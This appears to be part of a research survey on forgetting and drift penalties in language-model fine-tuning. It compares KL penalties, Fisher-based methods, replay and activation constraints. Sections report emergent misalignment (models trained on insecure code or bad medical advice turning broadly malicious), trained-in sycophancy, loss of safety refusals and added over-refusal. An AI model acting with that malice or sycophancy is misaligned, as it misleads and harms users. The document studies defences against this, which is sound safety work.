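Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that new-task KL is the wrong quantity. They prove a limit on forgetting that uses the forward KL on old-task inputs:

loss in average score ≤ B · √( H · KL_token / 2 )

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum reply length in tokens, and KL_token is the average per-token KL on replies from the old model. The proof first shows that the average score can fall by at most B times the total variation between the two models' replies. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL, and the KL of a whole reply is at most H times the per-token average.

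The guarantee always holds, but it quickly becomes loose as KL grows. With scores between 0 and 1 and replies of 200 tokens, a per-token KL of 0.0001 limits the drop in score to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 the limit is 100 points, which is the full range of the score. Because the guarantee only sets an upper limit, a high KL does not imply that the model has forgotten anything. KL measured on the new task provides no such guarantee unless the two tasks have similar inputs.

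Luo and colleagues also question how well reinforcement learning preserves abilities. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation and reading financial charts. With GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, average accuracy fell from 59.3% immediately after training on each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. A KL penalty on new-task inputs raised GRPO's final average to 52.2%, but they report no consistent gain across model sizes.

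Luo and colleagues' method penalises movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It ended at 67.3%, with much lower KL on the old tasks than another reinforcement-learning method that ended at 55.9%. The formula would predict this, but a comparison of two methods cannot show how closely old-task KL tracks forgetting. They also say that *RL's Razor* attributes low forgetting partly to a KL penalty, although its language-model experiments used none.

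A mathematical model suggests why forward KL might be a better warning than reverse KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) treats a model's outputs as a mixture of old and new behaviour, where β is the share of old behaviour, and distinguishes a fall in β from a change in the old behaviour itself. If the two behaviours do not overlap, the supervised loss on new data contains the term ln(1 / (1 − β)), which is 2.30 when β is 0.9, 0.69 when β is 0.5 and 0 when β is 0. Training therefore keeps reducing β towards zero, even if the model could still produce the old behaviour perfectly.

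Their formulas also show how each KL responds. Suppose that the reference has an old share of 0.9 and training changes only the share.

| New share of old behaviour | Forward KL from the reference (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 | 2.29 |

Reverse KL can never exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, in this case. Forward KL keeps rising as the old behaviour disappears.

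In this theory, reinforcement learning preserves the share of old behaviour partly because its target distribution is assumed to include that behaviour already, while supervised training uses only new data. Mixing old examples into the supervised data makes the model keep the old behaviour in the same proportion.

### What an average hides

Mean KL can rank two changes in the wrong order. Suppose that each input has two possible answers, and that one model matches the reference on 999 inputs out of 1,000 but drops from 99% to 1% on the right answer to the last. The KL on that input is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats, which adds only 0.0045 to the mean. Another model is slightly less confident everywhere, giving the right answer 80% where the reference gave 90%. Its mean KL is about 0.037 nats, roughly eight times as large, although it still favors the right answer on every input.

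| Change | Mean forward KL (nats) | Mean total variation | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input in 1,000 falls from 99% right to 1% right | 0.0045 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Every input falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.1 | 0% |

The second model has about eight times the mean KL of the first, but it gives the same answers as before if it always picks its most likely answer. A limit of 0.01 nats would therefore reject it and accept the first model, which lost an ability. If the second model samples answers from its probabilities instead, its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

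The share of changed answers ranks the two models correctly, but it is also an average, and a developer can easily miss a loss of 0.1%. A random sample of 100 inputs, the number that Chen and colleagues used to estimate KL, has about a 10% chance of including any input of a type that makes up 0.1% of the total. Averaging over tokens can hide a loss within a reply in the same way. If the probability of a single decisive token in a 200-token solution falls from 99% to 1%, the per-token KL is 0.023 nats, which is less than for the harmless shift.

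KL is also a poor measure of rare outputs with serious effects. If the probability of some reply rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the forward KL is about 0.001 nats and the reverse KL about 0.006. How much this change matters depends on the reply, which is why the limit proved by Luo and colleagues includes B, the range of scores. If one reply can do unlimited damage, B is infinite, and no positive KL, however small, guarantees low average damage.

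### Following single facts

*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) avoids averages by tracking a margin for each fact, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. The model has forgotten the fact if the margin falls below zero. The margin falls from 4.6 to −4.6 for the input that flipped, and from 2.2 to 1.4, still above zero, for the harmless shift.

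They tried to predict forgetting before it happened. At intervals during a trial run of LoRA fine-tuning, they moved the weights slightly in each of eight directions, replayed the rest of the run and recorded how every margin changed. A linear model built from these responses predicted the effects of further small movements with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest change on which they had tested the linear model. Fisher scores are also justified by accuracy for small weight changes, which was not enough to predict forgetting here.

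Su and Zhang could still use the measurements to identify some facts as safe. A fact's sensitivity to the weights changes during the run, and they calculated how far this could shift the fact's margin, then compared the result with the smallest margin in the trial run. The fact survived in all 44,976 combinations of a fact and a test run where that margin was larger than the possible shift. These were 31% of the facts that had survived the trial run. Most of the others survived too, but the method could not be used to identify which ones would.

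They noticed this pattern after seeing some of the results, then checked 43 new settings, where the stricter of their tests, which relies on the pattern, made no errors. The measurements took a median of 38 times the computation of an ordinary run, and the runs lasted at most 80 steps with a simple optimiser. A developer would hardly use that much computation for a single update, though it could make sense when many users adapt the same model in similar ways.

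### Changed, suppressed or lost

All of these measures treat a changed output as a possible loss, but some changes are correct. A model that learns the name of a new prime minister should stop giving the old one. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines forgetting by whether a learner's predictions stay consistent with one another when it updates, rather than by accuracy or the amount of change.

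For example, a learner who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 1/2. A standard Bayesian rule raises this to 2/3 after one head and lowers it to 1/3 after one tail. The learner expected each result half the time, and 2/3 and 1/3 average to 1/2, so the updates are consistent with the original prediction. A learner who moved to 0.9 after a head and 0.3 after a tail would average 0.6, which contradicts the original prediction. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating involves no forgetting in their sense. Yet the consistent learner's forward KL after one head is 0.059 nats, more than for the shift from 0.9 to 0.8, so drift alone cannot distinguish learning from forgetting.

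A model can also stop using knowledge it still has. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial language in which every symbol has six possible expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three. But when one of those appeared in their input, the models could still use it to predict what came next, and their internal representations of it stayed almost the same. This knowledge began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

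Tripling the learning rate made the models stop producing the deleted expansions three times as soon, but made the internal knowledge decay nine times as soon. Luo and colleagues explain that new training data pushes the outputs consistently in one direction, and t steps of size η in the same direction move a weight by ηt. In their account, the internal knowledge erodes through accumulated noise. Random steps move a weight by only about η√t, so the time they take to move it a given distance falls with the square of the learning rate.

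They found the same pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after step 100. Adding French back to the training data before that point restored its French writing immediately, while relearning was much slower later. Tests on two larger code models showed a similar separation between output and representation only in some cases.

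An output measure would show a large loss during the early stage, when a little retraining could still undo it. Weight distance may be the better warning of permanent loss. In the artificial language, the weights kept drifting long after the outputs had settled, and the internal knowledge decayed at about the same distance from the starting weights at every learning rate. A penalty on that distance delayed or prevented the decay, but the models still dropped the deleted expansions.

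## Keeping a model aligned while it learns a narrow task

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on others. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow harmful task becomes broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and it then gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three model families, in models with only half a billion weights, and after training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter.

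This is a demanding test for a drift penalty because the model has to change a great deal on the training task, while the penalty should prevent changes on inputs that the training data doesn't contain.

The effect also depends on details of the data, so results from a single dataset should be read with caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in reply length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. When the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

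### Teaching only the bad medical advice

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model give bad medical advice without changing anything else. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but about 40% of its replies to general questions were also misaligned.

Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not keep the model aligned while it learned to give bad medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment fell to 0% at a ratio of 1 to 12, but at that ratio the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

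A KL penalty worked much better. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a similar one in another field, such as finance, with a good answer and a bad one. During training, the penalty kept the new model's probabilities on these texts close to the original chat model's. The trained model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned replies to the general test questions.

The comparison texts included bad answers, which would have been harmful as ordinary training data. They are safe to use in a KL penalty because the penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to the original model's rather than training it to reproduce the text.

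A model can score 0% for general misalignment when training has moved it in the harmful direction, but not far enough to affect the test. With a weaker penalty, some models showed no general misalignment until the researchers multiplied the trained weight changes by a constant. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the changes produced no general misalignment.

### Which solution is closer to the original?

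Soligo and colleagues then asked why ordinary training finds the broad solution. They compared broad and narrow versions of a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a rank-32 LoRA adapter, and a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to a layer's activations. Each applied to a single layer in the middle of the model.

They first rescaled each trained change to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size. When they replaced part of each change with noise in a perpendicular direction, keeping the total size the same, the narrow solution's loss rose faster. Finally, they continued training narrow models without the KL penalty, and the models became broadly misaligned.

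These results count against using a penalty on weight distance. If the broad solution has both a lower loss and a smaller distance from the reference, it also has a lower total of loss plus penalty for any positive λ. For example, suppose the broad solution has a loss of 1.0 at a distance of 2, and the narrow solution has a loss of 1.1 at a distance of 3. With λ = 0.1 and squared distances, the totals are 1.4 and 2.0, so the penalty widens the gap between the solutions from 0.1 to 0.6. A very strong penalty would prevent broad misalignment, but only by preventing the model from learning the task.

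This is an inference from the sizes of the trained changes, not a result of training with such a penalty. The inference is most direct for the steering vector, whose size is exactly its distance from the original model. For LoRA, the size of the two added matrices only roughly indicates how far the full weights have moved.

Comparing outputs reverses the ranking. The broad solution's KL divergence from the chat model was about twice the narrow solution's, on both medical and general questions. The penalty did not cover medical questions, so the result on those questions agrees with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that KL divergence on the new task can be a sign of damage elsewhere.

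Importance scores might also favour the narrow solution. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad change affects the model's predictions more than the narrow one does on text like its pre-training data. A full Fisher matrix computed on such text should therefore penalise the broad change more heavily than a narrow change of the same size. A diagonal version could miss much of this difference because it ignores how weight changes combine.

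One possible reason for the broad solution's lower loss is that a narrow model has to recognise which questions are medical. A question about jaw pain, for example, could be medical or dental. If the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 where the broad model gives 0.99, their losses are 0.051 and 0.010. Rare errors matter more, because if the narrow model misclassifies one question in a hundred and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01, that question alone adds 0.046 to the average loss. This account is a hypothesis, and it does not explain why bad medical advice and malice on other subjects share a direction.

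### Seven methods with little alignment data

Developers rarely have examples of every behaviour they want to keep, so *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods that use only a small set of examples of good behaviour, called alignment data. This set was less than a quarter the size of the training data and did not cover all the situations in which misalignment appeared.

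The simplest method mixes the alignment data into the training data, sometimes with extra weight. The KL penalty penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the alignment data, and another method penalises changes in its activations at every layer. Gradient projection removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient of the loss on the alignment data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse replies. O-LoRA learns the task and the alignment data in perpendicular sets of directions.

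The last method, Safe LoRA, doesn't need alignment examples. It subtracts the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version and treats the difference as a safe direction. It then projects the LoRA update onto the space this difference defines. A developer can apply it after fine-tuning.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies as alignment data. The aim was again a model that gives bad medical advice but stays aligned elsewhere. Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 100. Replies scoring below 80 counted as misaligned, and none of the original model's replies did.

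Every method involved a trade-off between general alignment and success on the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Mixing in the alignment data made general alignment slightly worse, and giving that data more weight improved alignment but made the model learn the task less well. Safe LoRA did worse than the other plotted methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that Azarbal and colleagues left it off their plots. The results varied little between runs.

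In the second experiment, which used more ordinary training data, Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma 2B to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Some users in the data asked for the answer, while others proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the data contained no examples of disagreement. The model got better at mathematics, including a related operation absent from the data. But it also became more sycophantic, confirming false claims including on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This effect was strongest in mathematics and weaker for capital cities and medical advice.

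The alignment data here were replies that corrected false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best balance between mathematical ability and resistance to false claims. The KL penalty and the activation penalty also looked promising, while Safe LoRA again did poorly. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the difference between the base and aligned weights captures refusals but not resistance to sycophancy, and that alignment training may even weaken this resistance.

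Gradient projection's lead is much less certain than the KL penalty's result in the medical experiment. With six runs per method, the 95% intervals were wide, and sycophancy varied greatly from run to run even under ordinary fine-tuning. Gradient projection also has no strength setting, so it produced only one point to compare with the other methods' curves.

### Why a KL penalty makes better use of the data

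Mixed training and the KL penalty used the same alignment texts, but mixed training raises the probability of the exact replies in them. Those replies came from a preference dataset, not from the model, and some were better than the alternative but not especially well aligned. A model can learn the patterns of a few hundred such replies without keeping its broader good behaviour.

The KL penalty instead pulls the model towards the original model's probabilities. It has no gradient until the model drifts from them, whereas the next-word loss pushes the model from the first step towards the replies in the text.

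Part of the KL penalty's advantage may therefore come from the unsuitable text used in mixed training. If the original model had written the replies, both methods would have the same gradient on average, as Marek and colleagues showed for replay. Azarbal and colleagues agree that this experiment would be worth running. They also found that mixed training worked better with more diverse safety examples. Soligo and colleagues, too, found that a KL penalty succeeded where mixed training failed, but their good advice in other fields came from GPT-4o rather than the original model, so their comparison has the same weakness.

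### Protection fades with distance

Alignment data best protected behaviour related to its own subject. In the sycophancy experiment, it prevented sycophancy about greatest common divisors only when it corrected false claims about them, and not when it covered more distant subjects.

Azarbal and colleagues studied this pattern in a simpler task. They taught Gemma 2B to name a colour for each combination of a point and a trigger word. The triggers came from seven categories, including foods, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions and random character strings. The model learned the rule perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to give different colours for positive emotions only, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

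Next, they added a few examples of the original rule to the new training data. Examples with one trigger from another category mostly protected only that trigger, except among the random strings, where examples with one string restored much of the accuracy on the others. With five triggers from one category, the protection began to spread to other categories. Negative emotions, which are closely related to the category that had changed, recovered most slowly.

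Alignment data therefore seems to work best when it is close to the behaviour it should protect, and that behaviour seems hardest to protect when it is close to the new task. The toy experiment used mixed training rather than a KL penalty, which might spread protection further. Even so, the result is a reason to choose comparison inputs that resemble the new task but should get the old response. The financial questions that Soligo and colleagues modelled on their medical examples are inputs of this kind, which may have helped them reach 0%.

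### When new behaviour is meant to spread

The medical experiments may make a KL penalty look better than it is, because they aim to confine everything the model learns to one subject, which is what the penalty does. Developers usually want some of the new behaviour to spread to other subjects. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Inoculation Adapters* and test methods on data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together.

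In one of their nine tests, Riché and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. Both answering in French, the wanted trait, and emergent misalignment, the unwanted one, could spread to other subjects. The KL penalty used general-purpose conversations as comparison inputs, and the researchers chose the best of three penalty strengths for each test. It still had the worst overall balance between wanted and unwanted traits of the existing methods they tried.

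The choice of comparison inputs probably contributed to this result. If the original model answers ordinary requests in English, a penalty that preserves those answers works against the wanted change to French. A developer could use French answers to protect the model's other behaviour, but would first need to know which changes are wanted.

The inoculation adapter method tries to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait while it learns a task. It first trains one LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, using different data. This adapter stays attached but frozen while a second adapter learns the task. Because the combined model already has the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

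The basic method and two variants gave the best trade-offs on average, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much better they were. The basic method also kept less of the wanted trait than some alternatives. The results show that a KL penalty can suppress good changes along with bad ones. Testing only on narrow misalignment would miss this, so *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also tests its methods on harmless tasks.

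### Importance scores for refusals

A more familiar alignment problem is that models stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, even when the data is harmless. Here the developer knows which behaviour to protect and can collect suitable prompts. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compares penalties on weights with methods that preserve outputs or activations in this setting.

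Llama 2 7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned with LoRA on school mathematics or computer code. Attack success in the table is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores harmful prompts with the safe model's logits and penalises later changes to those logits. This version of Learning without Forgetting penalises changes to the last layer's activations on the new data, so it needs no stored examples. A-GEM removes the part of the new task's gradient that conflicts with the gradient on stored examples.

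| Method | Attack success after maths (%) | Maths score (%) | Attack success after code (%) | Code score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

EWC gave the weakest protection of the four. Like EWC, Learning without Forgetting had no access to stored prompts, so that access does not explain the whole difference. EWC protected too little after training on mathematics but seriously hindered learning on code, so a separate λ for each task might have helped. Its effect may also depend on the model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that EWC made Llama 3.1 less safe.

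The ranking changed when the user's data contained harmful examples. With 10% harmful data mixed into the mathematics data, attack success was 2.3% with DER, 2.7% with Learning without Forgetting and 16.6% with A-GEM. With 20%, it rose to 3.5% with DER and 55.6% with Learning without Forgetting. Safe LoRA also did poorly, with an attack success of 72.4% after training on film reviews with 10% harmful data, close to the 78.3% of ordinary fine-tuning.

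DER also led to more unnecessary refusals. After the mathematics training with 10% harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that only looked dangerous, compared with 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting. Some of these refusals may have come from the safe model, but Alssum and colleagues do not report its refusal rate in that comparison.

AlignGuard-LoRA is a more elaborate way to use the Fisher information. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, split each LoRA update ΔW into two parts. They compute an empirical Fisher matrix F for each layer and find the few directions that account for about 80% of its total. The part of the update along these directions is ΔW_A, which they treat as critical to alignment. The rest, ΔW_T, is free to learn the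 task. Training then minimises

L_task + λ_A ‖F^½ ΔW_A‖² + λ_T ‖H^½ ΔW_T‖² + overlap penalty

The first penalty works like EWC's but applies only along the sensitive directions. The second penalty stabilises the task part, with H as an optional matrix of weights. The overlap penalty discourages the two parts from using the same weights or pointing in the same direction.

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 refused 91.3% of the unsafe prompts in a test that Das and colleagues designed. After training on summarisation, it refused 71.4% with ordinary LoRA and 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. The two methods gave nearly the same scores on general language tasks.

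The explanation for this result is open to doubt because the Fisher matrix is computed from the loss on the new task. Its largest values mark the directions that matter most to that task, which may not be the ones that control refusals. Das and colleagues respond that movement along high-scoring directions reduced refusals the most. That would make the scores useful in this case, but computing them from refusals would be more direct.

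Part of the overlap penalty also cannot work as described. One of its terms is the squared cosine of the angle between ΔW_A and ΔW_T, but the projection makes the two perpendicular, so this term is always zero and has no effect on training. Yet Das and colleagues report that removing it increased alignment drift by 11.4%. They also claim that the method reduces drift by up to 50%, which is inconsistent with these refusal rates, where the drop disappeared entirely. The method may well preserve refusals, but these results don't establish that Fisher scores are the reason.

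### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a developer should constrain weights and activations at the same time. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, a small change in its output, before the activation function, is approximately

W₀Δh + ΔW h₀

The first term comes from a change in the layer's input and the second from a change in its weights. Freezing W does not remove the first term if weights in earlier layers can still change, because those changes can alter h. Keeping h fixed on chosen prompts does not limit how a change in W affects other prompts.

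Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC) runs the original model on harmful prompts that the model refuses. It records the inputs to the last weight matrix in each feed-forward block it protects and finds the directions along which those inputs are close to zero. During fine-tuning, it projects the gradient so that updates change only how the matrix responds to inputs along those directions. The matrix's output on the recorded inputs therefore stays almost the same.

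For the second constraint, Peng and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder mostly on harmful prompts that the model refused, then selected the 100 features most closely connected with refusal. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps these features near their original values on harmful prompts.

They fine-tuned four models on film reviews, news classification and mathematics, then measured the percentage of replies to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. The averages below are calculated from the scores for the three tasks. Two of them differ from the published averages, which are 17.8 for Llama 2 with weights only and 19.0 for Llama 3 with activations only.

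| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

The weight constraint alone provided most of the protection. Adding the activation penalty helped three of the models but made Mistral less safe, although the theory suggests that combining the two should always be better. Models trained with both constraints learned the tasks better than models trained with either one alone, with average accuracy between 84% and 88%.

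CWAC also reduced unsafe replies when the film-review data contained harmful examples. With 5% harmful data, Llama 2 gave unsafe replies 10.5% of the time after training with CWAC, compared with 72.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 50% harmful data, the rates were 30.8% and 82.0%.

CWAC preserves each protected matrix's output on chosen prompts, but lets weights move any distance in directions that have little effect on the recorded inputs. Its success therefore does not support using plain weight distance. Peng and colleagues compared CWAC with five other safety methods but not with a KL penalty on the same harmful prompts, so it is unclear whether its added complexity is necessary. They tested refusals of openly harmful requests, but emergent misalignment is harder to guard against this way because the developer may not know which prompts to record.

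## What staying close to the reference costs

The KL penalty that confined bad advice to medicine can also stop a model from learning a harmless task. Holding a model near its reference limits what it learns, uses more memory and computation, and may require data that represents the old behaviour. Reducing one of these drawbacks often makes another worse.

### Five defences for a fine-tuning service

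Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service on data the customers choose, so the companies need a safeguard against emergent misalignment that doesn't harm performance on ordinary tasks. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, compares five kinds of safeguard on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, using 5,400 examples of each.

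The safeguards tested included a KL penalty and LDIFS, a penalty on internal features, both computed on the customer's own training data. Preventive steering adds a direction associated with "evil" replies to the model's activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction. Inoculation prompting does something similar by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The remaining safeguard mixes harmless conversations into the training data, in this case 5% extra.

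The best version of the mixing method selects the conversations. It compares how well the aligned model and three deliberately misaligned models predict each candidate reply, and keeps the replies with the highest

(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where each L is an average loss per token and ε is a small constant. A reply with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. The method also drops refusals, because including them made more of the trained model's replies incoherent.

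A language model then judged replies to general questions and to held-out questions on the training subject. Harmful replies on the training subject count as successful learning here, because the test measures how much each safeguard interferes with learning from the data. The table shows the published scores for the smaller model, averaged over the four datasets.

| Safeguard | Misaligned replies, general (%) | Misaligned replies, training subject (%) | Incoherent replies, general (%) |
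|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random safe data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

On the legal data, the KL penalty cut general misalignment from 25.3% to 2.2%, but it also cut harmful legal replies from 22.7% to 8.7%. Selected safe data cut general misalignment to 0.8% and left harmful legal replies at 21.7%.

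LDIFS barely reduced misalignment. It also barely affected learning at any strength from 0.01 to 1, so even the strongest penalty may have been too weak.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected safe data works best overall, and their results on the smaller model support this. On the larger model, the two methods are closer. With 5% extra data, general misalignment averaged 4.5%, compared with 2.8% under the KL penalty and 30.3% with no safeguard. The KL penalty again reduced learning far more, and raising the extra data to 50% lowered general misalignment to 0.3%. Selecting the data also requires training misaligned models first, but they don't have to be trained on the customer's subject. For the insecure code, the researchers used models trained on harmful legal, medical and security advice, and the selected data still worked.

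### Harmless tasks that contradict the reference

Kaczér and colleagues tested how much staying close to the reference hurts performance on harmless tasks. They wrote arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. For example, if + and × swap places, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. They also used questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and trained a smaller model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning. The column for swapped operators gives the range over three versions of the task.

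| Training | Ordinary operators (%) | Swapped operators (%) | Faroese (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 0–1 | 0 | 66.3 |
| No safeguard | 37.0 | 30–38 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0–1 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Preventive steering | 36.8 | 32–39 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.9 | 34–38 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Safe data, 5% | 37.1 | 33–38 | 40.3 | 91.3 |

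The safe data was selected for the first three tasks and random for reinforcement learning. With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators. In reinforcement learning, the three-point drop is about as large as the variation between runs, but stronger penalties clearly lowered accuracy, to 78.3% at a strength of 0.3 and to 61.3% at 1.0, which is below the untrained model's accuracy.

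The penalty opposed the task because it compared the two models on the task's own data. Suppose that the reference gives the new right answer almost no probability, and let q be the probability that the new model gives it. With forward KL, the loss on that answer plus the penalty is smallest when

q = 1 / (1 + λ)

This is 0.91 for λ = 0.1, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.09 for λ = 10. The experiment used λ = 0.1, so the conflict alone should have lowered the scores without reducing them to zero. A difference in scale might explain the zero scores. If a program adds up the KL over 100 tokens but averages the task loss over them, a λ of 0.1 acts like a λ of 10.

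A penalty on other inputs avoids this direct conflict. It restricts the new task only where the two kinds of input depend on the same weights, which may be why Soligo and colleagues could still train a model to give bad medical advice while penalising drift in other fields. The conflict would return if the comparison inputs included ordinary sums worded exactly like the swapped ones.

The Faroese result shows that staying close to the original model doesn't always hurt performance on a task where that model scores low. The answers are passages copied from a text, so the original model may have given the right words a fair probability but failed the exact-match test by adding other words. The score with the KL penalty comes from one run, but five runs without a safeguard had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so the penalty probably did no harm.

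A penalty on the task's own data can also fail to protect the model's other abilities. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on worked answers to financial questions, with and without a reverse KL penalty on those answers. Without the penalty, the model scored 73.4% on finance, and its average on five older benchmarks fell from 78.0% to 23.6%. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, it scored 66.0% on finance and only 10.6% on the older benchmarks. On science questions, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered task accuracy from 81.7% to 75.9% and raised the average on the older benchmarks only from 62.5% to 64.3%.

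Chavan and colleagues found that a KL penalty on the new task's answers didn't prevent forgetting, but Marek and colleagues almost eliminated forgetting with a KL penalty on broad text. Chavan and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that KL penalties in general don't prevent forgetting.

In reinforcement learning, a fixed reference is also limited because it contains nothing the model has learned since training began. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares KL penalties with replay of the model's own successful attempts. In mathematics, penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 both reduced the model's gains, and the model still lost more of them than it did with replay. In coding, the original model could already solve most problems at least once in 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved this ability, but only by sharply limiting improvement.

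### A weak penalty with replay

Staying close to the reference can sacrifice little when the new task is close to what the model already does. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, covers five such tasks, including simplifying text and writing headlines. They trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples of each, using four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Even this short training lowered the largest model's score on general benchmarks by 20.9 points, to slightly below the smallest model's starting score.

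Their remedy combines a reverse KL penalty on the new examples with "approximate replay", ordinary next-token training on public web text that resembles the unavailable pre-training data. In the table, learning is the gain in BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference answer and was about 81 before training. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Web texts per new example | KL strength | Forgetting (points) | Learning (points) |
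|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Without replay, a penalty strength of 0.001 nearly halved forgetting without reducing learning. A strength of 0.01 removed over 90% of the forgetting but also more than a quarter of the learning. Adding one web text per example to the weaker penalty cut forgetting to 2.8 points and kept all the learning. At that strength, using seven web texts instead of three brought no further improvement.

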